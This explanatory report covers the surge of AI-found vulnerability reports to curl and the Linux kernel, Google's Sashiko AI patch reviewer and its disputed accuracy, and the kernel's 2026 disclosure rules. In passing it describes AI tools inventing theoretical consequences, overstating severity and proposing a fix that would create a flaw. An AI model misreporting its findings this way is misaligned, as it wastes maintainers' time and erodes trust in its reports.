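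Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. It also moved from HackerOne, a website that handles vulnerability reports, to GitHub, but its maintainers were disappointed and went back in March. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the reports had changed from the day curl returned. He also replied to Kroah-Hartman in hanno's thread in March, agreeing that curl too was seeing many accurate findings made with AI tools.

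| Period | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to April 2025 | 520 | 78 (15%) | 104 (20%) | 338 (65%), of which 11 slop |
| January to early July 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Not given | Slop alone about 20% |
| Three weeks of December 2025 | 27 | 2 (7%) | Not given | Not given |
| About January 2026 | Not given | 3 to 5% | Not given | Slop alone 30 to 70% |
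| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15 to 16% | Much higher share than before | Slop "not a problem anymore" |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 | Not given | Not given |
| November 2026, one automated scan | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

The December row adds up the counts in the emails of 13, 20 and 27 December 2025. It leaves out some good reports that arrived by email instead of through HackerOne.

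The share of curl's reports that were vulnerabilities only returned to its level before the slop. The share that were ordinary bugs rose more, from 20 percent under the bounty to an average of about 43 percent in 2026 before the November scan. Together the two shares total nearly 60 percent, though they cover slightly different months. So most of curl's reports were real in Kroah-Hartman's sense, but about two in five still were not.

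The number of genuine vulnerabilities reported to curl rose far more than the percentage of reports that were genuine. In mid-2025, curl received two reports a week and 5 percent were genuine, which meant one vulnerability about every ten weeks. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) says curl was getting more than one report a day by late May 2026. At 15 percent genuine, that makes roughly one vulnerability a week. By mid-November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, the same number that the bounty programme had turned up between 2019 and July 2025.

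Stenberg dates the change to "maybe at some point in March", close to Kroah-Hartman's date of late February. He would have had trouble noticing it earlier, because curl was taking reports through GitHub in February and received fewer than usual. In his *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026, he mentions both slop and one real vulnerability in the new inbox.

### What the newest scans of curl found

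The November figures come from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks open-source projects for security problems. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by Stenberg, describes how curl's maintainers asked to join and received an email on 5 November announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Four of the 45 were not faults at all, a much lower false-positive rate than the quarter to a third in Samuel's notes on Kroah-Hartman's August talk. One of the four had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

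The scanner was much worse at telling which faults mattered for security. Of the 41 real faults, the team accepted 5 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The team had recently made its test for low-severity vulnerabilities stricter, so it might have accepted a few more a year earlier. But the result had been similar in June, before that change. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues, of which the team confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026.

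Stenberg complains that models try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. The bugs found this way are real, but no user has run into them and perhaps none will. He also found that some of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right, though more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. His opinion was lower in February, when he said that AI patches were never good.

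Some of the finds are serious. Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same scanner to find a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. Tong reported it on 15 September, and curl's team confirmed it within hours. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) and a later post explain that it was curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023 and that the team brought its next release forward by two weeks. An attack would have to meet so many conditions that a crash is the most likely result. Even so, Anthropic's Mythos model had found only one low-severity problem when it first scanned curl that spring, so a nearly clean result from one AI scan is weak evidence that the code is safe.

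### Whether bounties caused the slop

Curl said it ended its bug bounty because the program gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, in a notice quoted by TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Payments ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg thought this difference was why people who submitted slop reports always claimed to have found a critical flaw.

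But the same bounty had worked well for years. Curl paid just over $90,000 for its 81 vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. The main change was in the time it took to write a report. Suppose a researcher in 2020 spent 20 hours on each report and one in six earned the minimum $500, which comes to about $4 an hour. If someone with a chatbot spends ten minutes on each report and only one in 20 earns $500, the pay is $150 an hour. The working times are invented, but bad reports would still pay better even if the true times were quite different.

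Removing the bounty had less effect than this suggests. Reports to curl did fall in February, but slop kept coming, and on 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". At FOSDEM, someone from another project said its AI reports had risen by 600 percent even though it had never paid a bounty. Many senders sincerely believed the chatbot had found something and were not after money.

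In March, when curl no longer offered a bounty, the number of reports doubled and most of the slop disappeared. Ending the bounty may have helped reduce the slop, but it can't explain the extra real reports, because it removed a reason to send them. In 2025 Stenberg had worried that skilled researchers would lose interest if curl stopped paying, but if any did, others more than replaced them.

Publicity may have partly replaced the bounty as an incentive to report bugs. Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 5 September 2026 that most of curl's queue came from the AI security company Aisle. A company that sells bug-finding software can advertise a CVE in a program as widely used as curl, so it benefits from finding one even if the project pays nothing. It also has a reason to check its reports, because a false one would embarrass it.

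Nobody can separate these causes using curl alone, because the project ended its bounty and changed platforms twice in about two months, just as the models were improving. A comparison with a similar project that kept its bounty through the spring would help.

### Systemd, Firefox and HAProxy

The systemd developer who replied in hanno's thread said, without giving counts, that the quality of AI reports had "skyrocketed" in late 2025, but that many of the bugs were not security bugs. In his view, language models can't understand even a slightly complicated security model. For instance, a crash caused by a badly written configuration file is worth fixing, but it isn't a security bug if only the administrator can edit the file.

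Böck answered that people have the same trouble. Spotting a bug is often easier than deciding whether it affects security, which is partly a value judgement. The curl scan supports both men, since the scanner misclassified 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, but curl's team also had to change its own criteria for telling the two apart that autumn.

Firefox has the highest success rate of these projects, because its developers confirmed all 112 memory errors that Anthropic reported. They only had to confirm that the faults were real, which is an easier standard to meet than getting a CVE from curl. Anthropic had also chosen and checked the reports before sending them, so the result shows what a well-funded team can achieve by checking its work. It doesn't show what Mozilla receives from the public, and Kroah-Hartman was talking about public reports.

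HAProxy, a program that spreads network traffic across several servers, provides weaker evidence than an unrelated project would, because its lead developer, Willy Tarreau, also supplied the main count of reports to the kernel security list. The accounts from the two projects therefore partly reflect one man's opinion. Tarreau also gave no number of valid and invalid reports for HAProxy when he told Torvalds in May about his own experience with AI tools.

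### The search for exceptions

In April 2026 Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects were seeing more and better reports. He listed 28 that were, including curl and the Linux kernel. Among the others are the Apache httpd web server, the programming languages Python and Ruby, the version-control system git, and the C library that most Linux programs depend on. The list also includes Firefox, HAProxy, and a few smaller applications such as Vikunja, a to-do list program.

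Stenberg called the poll unscientific. He didn't publish how many projects disagreed, and developers who still got only junk reports were less likely to answer a post about good ones. The replies in Böck's thread have the same weakness, and nobody there named a project whose AI reports were still mostly worthless.

Even the best evidence that the change was incomplete is limited. Curl received slop again in August, and the reporter, whom Stenberg thought "grossly misled by his AI", was banned, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 14 August 2026. The project with the 600 percent rise was still struggling at the start of February, though its reports may have improved since. Stenberg wrote in the autumn that slop had practically disappeared from curl in the spring and that many users wrongly believed it was still a problem.

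Many widely used projects therefore very likely saw the change, and it would be surprising if the kernel were an exception. Slashdot quotes Kroah-Hartman as telling the Register that "All open source projects" saw it, which goes well beyond the evidence. Even 28 projects are a tiny part of open-source software, and most are ones that a security company or a curious researcher would scan first. A small library that nobody has scanned may have received no AI reports of either kind.

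### Projects with too few people

On theCUBE, Kroah-Hartman worried most about projects much smaller than the kernel. Stenberg told FOSDEM that the median project has one maintainer, often working in spare time. Suppose that person has three hours a week and receives one good report. They have to confirm the fault, write a patch, work out which versions are affected, and publish a warning. That can easily take all three hours, and nobody else is there to handle the next report.

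Curl is much better staffed than that and still had trouble. In 2025 each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Seven reports a week would take 10 to 84 hours. Stenberg works on curl full time, typically 50 hours a week, but he said some of his colleagues might have only three. On one public holiday in May 2026, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as curl used to get in two months, according to his *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026. Later that month he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

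In June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would take no vulnerability reports in July. Only customers with paid support contracts could still get help. He acknowledged that attackers would remain active that month. The maintainers used the time to rest and return to work the reports had displaced, and Stenberg afterwards called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while.

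curl's maintainers had expected many reports when they reopened submissions, but Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 8 August 2026 reports only seven in the first week. At May's rate, about 30 would have been waiting if everyone had held their reports during the pause. Some people may have lost interest or turned to other projects, since other security teams that Stenberg belongs to saw no such slowdown. By early September curl's queue was long again, so the pause gave the maintainers roughly two months of relief.

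In late October the project began handling all but its most serious vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg hoped that outsiders would help assess the reports and check the fixes, as he explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and an earlier post. The policy gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before users have the fix, so high-severity reports stay private. A project with one maintainer can copy this policy, but it will only help if outsiders take part.

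### The OpenSSF programme and its backers

The OpenSSF programme that Robinson described at KubeCon was meant for projects like these. AI and cloud companies fund it, and its budget is apparently the Linux Foundation's $12.5 million in grants. Robinson said it would provide credits for commercial AI models and pay for people to help maintainers fit the tools into their work. He also wanted an AI adviser that would group similar patches and suggest the best ones. Kroah-Hartman answered "maybe" and said he would "love to see that."

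Much of this was still a plan in March. It is also small relative to the problem. If a developer costs $150,000 a year, $12.5 million pays for about 83 years of work, or about three people for one year at each of the 28 projects on Stenberg's list. Credits don't pay salaries, so the actual extra labour will be lower.

One objection to the programme is that the companies paying for it also sell the tools that cause the extra work. SiliconANGLE reports Robinson's view that tools from companies such as Anthropic can find hundreds of vulnerabilities in minutes, which adds greatly to maintainers' workload. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that AI overloads maintainers and also takes all the money. The credits may also bring the companies future business if maintainers get used to a particular model and later have to pay for it.

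The companies' tools found bugs that already existed. Stenberg thought that if Anthropic had not scanned curl, other people would have found the same bugs and reported them separately. He also warned in April that attackers could use the same tools. A single organised scan with reproducers is easier to handle than dozens of overlapping reports from strangers. This is also the argument for Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The Linux Foundation (2026) described it in a newsletter as a $100 million effort to find serious vulnerabilities in critical software and automate the fixes.

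The objection is stronger when it is about what the money buys. Curl already uses at least four AI tools to check its code. Stenberg instead asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but he didn't expect them to. No new company bought a support contract because of the July pause, even though a contract was the only way to get a vulnerability handled that month.

Anthropic ran the OSS Scanner scan on its own computers, but curl's maintainers then spent days judging 45 reports. When Stenberg wrote about it, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing and nobody had looked at the 23 ordinary bugs that came with them. He thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

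## AI review of patches sent to the kernel

Kernel developers also use AI to review patches for bugs before they are merged. Kroah-Hartman said in March that this was the main use of AI in the kernel. A bug that a reviewer catches on the mailing list never reaches a release, so nobody has to report it, triage it or backport a fix.

The best documented of these reviewers is Sashiko, an AI system developed at Google. Roman Gushchin, an engineer there, announced it on 17 March, nine days before the Register interview, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026). Google pays for the computing, but the Linux Foundation owns the code. From the start, Sashiko reviewed every patch sent to the main kernel list and several other lists.

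### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Sashiko collects patches from the mailing lists and applies each one to a copy of the kernel. It then gives a language model the patch, related files, earlier changes and written instructions (prompts). At launch the model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Chris Mason, a kernel developer, wrote the first versions of these prompts. Some are general, and others cover a single subsystem and list things that are hard to work out from its code. Mason had already tuned his prompts for the BPF subsystem by reading developers' replies to AI comments and adjusting the wording. Gushchin wrote that somebody now had to do the same for all the other subsystems.

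According to the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the project's documentation, a review has 11 stages:

- **Stages 1 to 7** each examine the patch from one angle: its overall aim, whether the code does what the explanation claims, the order in which the code runs, memory and other resources, locking, security, and hardware.
- **Stage 8** merges duplicate concerns.
- **Stage 9** compares the concerns with those that earlier stages dismissed, and keeps the ones that survive a check against the code.
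- **Stage 10** tries to verify what is left and rates its severity.
- **Stage 11** writes the result as a polite email with comments under the relevant lines.

The faulty patch for the imaginary network driver returns early on a null pointer without releasing a lock. Stage 3 should flag the new early return, and stage 5 should detect that the driver still holds the lock. Stage 8 combines the two concerns. Stage 10 then has to check whether the calling function releases the lock, in which case there is no bug. If it doesn't, the author gets a comment under the return line.

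Sashiko did all this by reading code. Another developer, talking with irogers, who was helping the Sashiko team, pointed out that the model had very few tools. That developer wanted the system to build the kernel with and without the patch and write an input that triggers the suspected bug. Carlini's agents at Anthropic worked this way. Sashiko's output also varies, so a second review of the same patch may miss a bug the first one found, or find a different one.

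### The test on 1,000 bugs

Gushchin tested Sashiko on an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent mainline kernel bugs, which he selected by their "Fixes:" tags. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53 percent of them (53.6 percent according to the project's documentation). It had found a little over 30 percent a couple of months earlier, and he credited the rise to improvements in the models, the review process and the subsystem prompts.

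It is unclear which patches Sashiko was shown. Each "Fixes:" tag links two patches, the repair and the earlier one that introduced the bug. The documentation describes the sample as the "last 1000 upstream commits with Fixed: tags", which literally means the repairs. That would be a strange test, because a repair no longer contains the bug, and its commit message usually describes the bug.

The sensible way to run the test is to take 1,000 recent fixes, follow each one's tag back to the older patch, and have Sashiko review that patch as if someone had just sent it. *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026), a reader's comment on LWN, also describes a test on patches that developers had merged and later fixed. Paf has contributed to Sashiko but doesn't speak for the project. This reading also fits Gushchin's remark that human reviewers had missed every one of the bugs.

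That remark is true only because of how he chose the sample. Suppose developers send in 1,000 patches that each contain a bug. Human reviewers catch 800 of the bugs, and the other 200 enter the kernel and get a "Fixes:" tag later. The human reviewers score zero on a test of those 200, although they caught 80 percent of the bugs. If Sashiko finds 53 percent of the 200, it catches 106 bugs that the reviewers missed, which is well worth having. But the test doesn't measure how many of the 800 Sashiko would have caught alone.

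The documentation's claim that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level therefore doesn't follow. The test does show that Sashiko can find many bugs that reviewers miss, and these may be harder to find than average for that reason. Gushchin added that some, such as certain build failures and performance problems, are very hard to find by reading the code, so a perfect score is probably impossible.

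With 1,000 bugs, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, so the improvement from the low 30s is much too large to be luck. Some of it could still fail to carry over to other bugs. If the team tested new prompts on the same 1,000 bugs, those prompts may work better on these bugs than on others. The model may also have seen some of the repairs in training. This contamination problem also affects tests of AI-written fixes.

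### Why the test can't measure false positives

Every patch in the sample had a known bug, and the score is the percentage of those bugs that Sashiko found, regardless of its other comments. A tool that flagged every line of every patch would therefore score close to 100 percent.

For example, suppose 20 of the next 100 patches contain a bug, and Sashiko finds about 11 of them. If it also makes 10 false comments, slightly more than half of its comments are right. If it makes 100 false comments, only about one in ten is right. Gushchin's test would give the same score in both cases.

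To measure false positives, the team would need patches known to be free of bugs. Gushchin asked for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits", but Stoakes doubted that the kernel had any. After checking reviews by hand, Gushchin thought Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes raised too many trivial points. The documentation gives a false-positive rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of those cases as a grey area.

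That limit matters because developers stop reading a tool's reports if it is wrong too often. In an LWN discussion, a reader recalled that the creators of Coverity, a commercial static analyser, aimed for fewer than 20 percent false positives and considered a rate above 30 percent to be bad. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, replied that a higher rate is acceptable for a tool that understands more of the code. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in pbonzini's recent patches, including a few small bugs.

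iabervon (2026), another LWN reader, worried that convincing false positives could also lead developers to change correct code and add bugs. Paf, who had never seen Sashiko wrongly insist that something was a bug, thought this worry was overblown, but neither of them had counted cases.

### Morton and Stoakes

The argument over false positives became heated in memory management, the subsystem that allocates memory to programs. On 19 March 2026, Stoakes (2026) posted nine patches under the title *mm/huge_memory* to tidy up one function. Andrew Morton, who maintains the subsystem, merged them and half a day later found that Sashiko's review contained a series of questions about them.

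Morton first suggested that authors take 24 hours to look at the AI review and prepare a new version if they needed one, then wait another 24 hours. Two days later he said he would no longer accept patches that Sashiko had failed to apply to its copy of the kernel, or any with questions that the author had not "resolved or convincingly refuted".

Stoakes had spent a 13-hour day revising three sets of patches. Two of them applied to Morton's version of the kernel but not to Sashiko's, so the new rule would have blocked them through no fault of his. He asked Morton not to adopt it. Another developer, Pedro Falcato, objected that Morton would make authors satisfy an AI when he didn't require an expert maintainer to review every patch. Morton answered that very few unreviewed patches got through. He wrote that the first rule was "don't add bugs" and that a tool that was right half the time was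 well worth checking. He was content to merge less code if it had fewer bugs.

Morton then searched his own emails for mentions of Sashiko and counted the replies from authors:

- 22 authors said that they needed to change their patches.
- 2 said that no change was needed.
- 1 reply was unclear.
- A few more said that their patch was fine but other code needed a change.
- Between 10 and 15 or so had not replied.

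He called this "a really high hit rate". The figure of about 60 percent usually attributed to him is Stoakes's calculation from these counts. Stoakes assumed 10 missing replies, left out the few about other code, and divided 22 by 35 to get 63 percent. The result depends heavily on how many replies are assumed missing. It is 55 percent with 15 missing, and 88 percent if we count only the authors who answered.

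Stoakes's main point was that the 63 percent counts whole reviews. A review passes if at least one of its comments is right, however many others are wrong. Suppose Sashiko makes four comments on every set of patches, and each has a 20 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ = 1 − 0.41 = 0.59

So 59 percent of the reviews would contain something real even though four out of five comments were wrong.

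The 20 percent is only an illustration. Stoakes estimated that about half of Sashiko's individual comments had some validity. A count in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) allows a rough check of that estimate. Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, extracted 466 comments from 204 memory-management reviews, or about 2.3 per review. If every review had that many independent comments, a rate of 63 percent per review would mean that about 35 percent of comments were right, and the range of 55 to 88 percent per review would become about 30 to 60 percent per comment.

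Stoakes's estimate is within that range, while the documentation's figure of at least 80 percent is well above it. But Morton's emails were not a random sample. He may have mentioned Sashiko mostly when its comments looked worth answering. The two sides may also have meant different things by a false positive. The tool's developers would count a comment about a real but trivial flaw as correct, while a maintainer with 50 other patches to read would consider it noise.

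The two men could therefore agree on the numbers and still disagree about the rule. If it takes 20 minutes to check a comment and half the comments are right, finding each valid one takes 40 minutes, which is worthwhile if it prevents a crash on thousands of machines. Stoakes objected that the maintainers under Morton would have to spend much of that time, and nobody had asked them. Some comments were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they mattered. A newcomer might keep rewriting good patches to satisfy false comments until a maintainer stepped in. Because each run of the AI review can produce new comments, an author might never finish answering them.

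He thanked Gushchin for the tool several times, used it in his own reviews and set out to fix bugs it had found in his patches. He wanted each maintainer to decide how to use it, and to look mainly at comments rated critical or high. By then the two had similar policies in mind. Gushchin agreed that nobody should have to answer every LLM comment, but thought it reasonable to ask authors to deal with the critical and high-severity ones.

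Stoakes seems to have the stronger argument about the rule as Morton first stated it, since a patch could be rejected because an experimental website had failed to apply it. But Morton's case for reading the reviews is also strong. Even at 35 percent, a few comments per patch set would turn up a real problem often enough to be worth an author's time. pbonzini similarly judged that the reviews were worth reading for developers submitting complex changes, but not yet for maintainers.

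### Comments about older bugs

Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so it also finds bugs that the patch didn't introduce. Exelbierd wanted to know whether this explained some of the frustration, and used a script to sort the comments by their wording. About 72 percent concerned the patch itself, 12 percent its effect on existing code, and 9 percent older bugs. The rest didn't fit any of the script's patterns.

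Four out of five reviews had no comments on older bugs. In the others, such comments took up 28 percent of the text on average. Almost none of them repeated a comment from another review. Exelbierd didn't check whether any of the comments were correct. pm215 (2026) pointed out in *does this undercount "complains about existing problem" ?* that the script recognised an older bug only when Sashiko had labelled it as one, so the true share is probably higher than 9 percent.

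These comments can be valuable even though they reach a developer who did not cause the bugs. In late May Kiryl Shutsemau, a developer at Meta, sent six fixes for older memory-management bugs that Sashiko had flagged while reviewing his new feature. He had first put the fixes at the front of the feature's patches, and reviewers asked him to send them separately.

### Sashiko since March

At launch, Sashiko's reviews appeared only on its website. Gushchin promised not to send them to a subsystem's mailing list unless its maintainers agreed. SeongJae Park, who maintains DAMON, the code that monitors how programs use memory, forwarded reviews of his own patches by hand. Kroah-Hartman, who received some of them in late March, found this odd and asked why. Park explained that Sashiko couldn't yet send email itself. Two weeks later, Park's *Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile* (2026) proposed written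 guidelines for using AI reviews in DAMON.

The reviews now go out by email, from a list of their own, and developers in several parts of the kernel have described their experience with them. In April Matthew Brost put Sashiko's "batting average" in graphics at about .500, but found that even the misses usually made people question an assumption in the patch. The published estimates so far count different things:

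| Source | Part of the kernel | What was counted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoakes, from Morton's counts | Memory management | Reviews with at least one correct comment | About 63% |
| Stoakes | Memory management | Single comments | About 50% |
| Brost | Graphics | Not specified | About 50% |
| Linux Foundation | Not specified | Limited manual checks | Over 80% |

In May the argument moved to review tags, the lines in a patch that record who reviewed it. Krzysztof Kozlowski announced that he would reject every review tag produced by AI tools. Guenter Roeck answered in *Stop false review statements* (Roeck, 2026) that he would ignore those objections in his own area until the kernel had an official policy. After several weeks of Sashiko's reviews, he trusted them "significantly more than human reviews". He wrote that Sashiko had found many real bugs, including some in patches that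 already carried a reviewer's tag. His experience fits Gushchin's test, which also concerned bugs that reviewers had missed.

In July, during another dispute that Sashiko had set off, Torvalds called AI a useful tool and said that Linux was not "one of those anti-AI projects", according to *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026). In October, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported that the kernel project was also using Meta's AI for reviews.

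Published measurements have not kept up with the models. Sashiko can now run on Claude and several other companies' models as well as Gemini, but in August its documentation still gave the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 53.6 percent of the bugs in the test. The Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, a page on a server for the networking developers' AI tools, gives the same figure. A newer model could well find more, but a higher score wouldn't settle the dispute between Morton and Stoakes, because the test ignores false comments.

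The need for review has grown. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, so tools that write code faster don't speed up development on their own. Kroah-Hartman's remark that AI was mostly for review was reasonable in March, when Sashiko was already reading every patch on the main list. By November, Stoakes said that half of what he saw in review was AI-generated, so the remark was no longer reliable.

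Sashiko also depends on Google's money. Corbet (2026), in *Development tools*, expected the company's generosity to end at some point and hoped that kernel developers would not have lost the ability to do their own reviews by then. One possible replacement is a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer who had asked irogers for more tools tried one, Kimi K2.5, on Sashiko's smallest set of test bugs. The early results were promising, but the model had trouble producing answers in the required format and used more text per review than the developer had expected.

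## The kernel's new rules for AI-found bugs and AI-written patches

Until May 2026, anyone who found a kernel vulnerability was supposed to report it privately to the maintainers and copy the security team, whatever tool they had used. The Linux kernel documentation made an exception for bugs that were already public or trivial to find, such as those found by a widely available scanner. The documentation didn't mention language models, though by that spring many people were running the same few models on the same code.

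Willy Tarreau rewrote the guide in stages. In early April he sent Kroah-Hartman patches that spelled out what every security report must contain. On 26 April he sent an email proposing extra requirements for reports made with AI tools, and Kroah-Hartman replied the next day. Larabel (2026), in *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation For What Qualifies As A Security Bug*, reported that Torvalds merged the new version on 15 May for Linux 7.1.

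### What counts as a security bug

The main test in the May guide is whether a bug crosses a trust boundary, meaning it lets someone do something that a correctly configured system should prevent. The new threat model document defines those boundaries. Kroah-Hartman wanted it partly so he could stop writing ["Once a driver is bound to the kernel, we trust the hardware"].

Besides the malicious disk images and fake USB devices described earlier, Tarreau listed several kinds of fault that developers should handle as ordinary bugs:

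- **Code that nobody should run in production.** This covers kernel versions that no longer receive fixes, features meant for debugging, and drivers in the staging directory.
- **Attacks that cost far more than they gain.** One example is building a complete keyboard emulator to read seven stray bytes of memory. Another is an attack that needs billions of attempts, which normal monitoring would detect long before it worked.
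- **Failures of a second line of defence.** The kernel has protections that make other bugs harder to exploit. A way around one of them is only a weakness unless it leads to a working attack.
- **Small accidental leaks.** A leaked kernel memory address deserves a fix, but an attacker can't do anything with it alone.

A model that reads code without running it can easily produce such findings. Tarreau complained that many AI-generated reports "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences". He wanted checkable facts, such as that any user can gain a particular privilege. He also asked reporters to put a short summary first, remove the formatting marks that models add, and test both the reproducer and the proposed fix.

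The guide also discourages reports about code that hardly anyone uses. If nobody has touched a file for more than a year and it has a single maintainer, the bug probably isn't worth that person's time. According to Rudra, Kroah-Hartman went further with one little-used driver, vme_user, and removed it after people kept finding bugs in it with language models.

### The argument for treating AI-found bugs as public

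In a 6 May reply to Tarreau, Torvalds proposed making AI-found bugs public, which Tarreau's first drafts did not do. He argued that the only reason for a private list is to keep a bug secret, and that a bug found with ordinary AI tools isn't secret. Handling it privately would then have no benefit and would make it harder to fix, because fewer people could help.

Kroah-Hartman had already described the same problem on 30 April, when he wrote on the public oss-security list that different groups were sending the kernel the same bug within the few days it took to merge a fix (greg k-h 2026). On 8 May he told Torvalds that he would "violently agree" with him. He thought that a full reproducer should stay private, but that a plain description of a bug could go to the public lists, where developers already handled bugs well.

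He also gave an early version of his theory that AI services pass on what their users find, but the rule doesn't depend on it. Tarreau had asked a model running on his own computer to look for one class of bug across all the networking code, and without a hint it found one that somebody had recently published. That is a single case, but it shows that duplicates can arise without sharing.

Tarreau still wanted an exception for the rare reporter who had guided a model to a bug that nobody else was likely to find, but he didn't know how to phrase it. The version he posted three days later has no such exception. In it, he acknowledges that reporters may have "valid reasons" to think a bug is still secret, but tells them to treat it as public anyway.

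The rule therefore covers bugs like Copy Fail, where Taeyang Lee supplied the starting idea and his company's tool searched for the bug. That is close to the case Tarreau wanted to exempt. The rule also depends on reporters being honest, because someone who wants an embargo can choose not to disclose the tool.

Tarreau also wanted to protect the maintainers. Some had never received a security report, and he thought a long, intimidating one written by a model could be painful to get. Under his plan, the security team would help them with private reports, while AI-found bugs would go to the maintainers and a public list, where other developers could help.

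Torvalds put the rule more bluntly in his announcement of 7.1-rc4, which GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but theyre making the security* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that anyone who found a bug with AI should assume somebody else had found it too. To be useful, he said, they should read the documentation, write a patch and add "some real value" to what the AI did.

### The November revision

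Torvalds merged a larger revision on 29 November, just before 7.4-rc5, according to Goodtech's *Linux 7.4*. It has 14 patches. Rudra reports that the biggest only reorders paragraphs, because six months of small edits had left the guide inconsistent. In the September copy of the Linux kernel documentation, for example, AI-assisted reports were assumed to go to a public list in one passage but reserved for the maintainers in another.

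The revision settles the matter by separating the fix from the evidence:

| | Before May 2026 | May guide | November guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of an AI-found bug | Private | Public | Short public description with the fix, full report private |
| Fix | Private at first | Public | Public |
| Reproducer | Sent with the private report | Kept back until maintainers ask | Sent privately to maintainers |

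Suppose a tester uses a model to find the use-after-free from the first section. Under the November guide, the tester would:

1. Write and test a fix, then send it to the public mailing list like any other patch. The explanation describes the mistake in the code but leaves out how to exploit it.
2. Send the maintainers the full report and the reproducer privately, with a pointer to the public patch so that they can match the two.
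3. Answer any questions within 7 days, because the maintainers will probably drop the report otherwise.

A first-time reporter must also wait until someone confirms that the report is in good shape before sending anything else. If the reporter's script has just produced 50 findings, the team then has to correct the format only once.

Several subsystems automatically test the patches on their lists before anyone merges them, and Sashiko reviews them too. A fix that a reporter sends privately instead of posting openly misses these checks, and somebody has to post it to the list later anyway.

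Pogorelec quotes the guide's warning that if a reproducer doesn't work, or the tool can't produce one, "the validity of the report should be seriously questioned". The September copy already contained the same warning. It is a good filter for invented bugs, but it will also cast doubt on some real ones. The race condition in the bonding driver was real, but an agent failed for hours before it could trigger the bug reliably.

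The kernel's separate instructions for AI tools deal with that problem better. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires a tool to disclose when it can't produce a reproducer or test its fix. The tool must also write a fix for every bug it finds, on the grounds that a model able to find a bug can almost always fix it. That reasoning is optimistic, given Kroah-Hartman's estimate that about a third of AI-written patches are wrong, but the next step requires the tool to test the fix and discard it if it fails.

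These instructions are written for the AI tools themselves, and people are supposed to have their tools read them before starting. In May, Tarreau was pleased that models seemed to pick up each update to the guide and mostly follow it. In November, he was still seeing a fair number of reports from people who had evidently not read the guide and presumably had not shown it to their tools either.

### What a public fix gives away

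The strongest argument against the new rules is that a public fix shows attackers where to look before users have installed it. Joshua Peisach made a version of this argument on 8 May, in reply to Kroah-Hartman. He wrote that anyone could in theory find the bug, but they would have to search for it, and disclosure tells many more people about a bug that few knew of. He suggested that the rule might at least be temporary, since the kernel contains a finite number of bugs.

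Peisach's example was Dirty Frag, a kernel vulnerability that its finders published at its own web address before there was a patch or a CVE. Under the November guide, a fix appears in public before anything else, so that part of his objection no longer applies, although attackers can still read the fix.

A published fix can quickly reveal the vulnerability behind it. Torvalds told a conference in Minneapolis that the developers used to fix a bug quietly and ask distributions to upgrade, and that usually nobody worked out what had happened. More recently, a blog post had explained the implications of a fix within three hours, according to The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes a similar case, in which an outsider recognised the security problem behind a change and ended an embargo by saying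 so. Both cases show that developers can't hide a vulnerability from attackers by publishing its fix without comment.

On the oss-security list, ROI AI objected that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under time pressure, whereas private reports let maintainers work at their own pace. The last point was less true of the kernel by then, because the number of private reports had become the main source of pressure.

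To illustrate the trade-off, suppose developers need 5 days to agree on a fix, distributions then need 4 to prepare updates, and users take 10 more to install them. If everyone keeps the bug secret until the updates are ready, an attacker who learns of it from the fix has 10 days to use it, while one who had already found it has all 19.

Now suppose the reporter posts the fix on the first day, and open review cuts the 5 days to 2. Both attackers have 16 days. Openness has taken 3 days from the attacker who already knew about the bug and given 6 to the one who didn't. If *p* is the chance that an attacker already has the bug, and both would do equal harm, openness is better when

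3*p* > 6(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3

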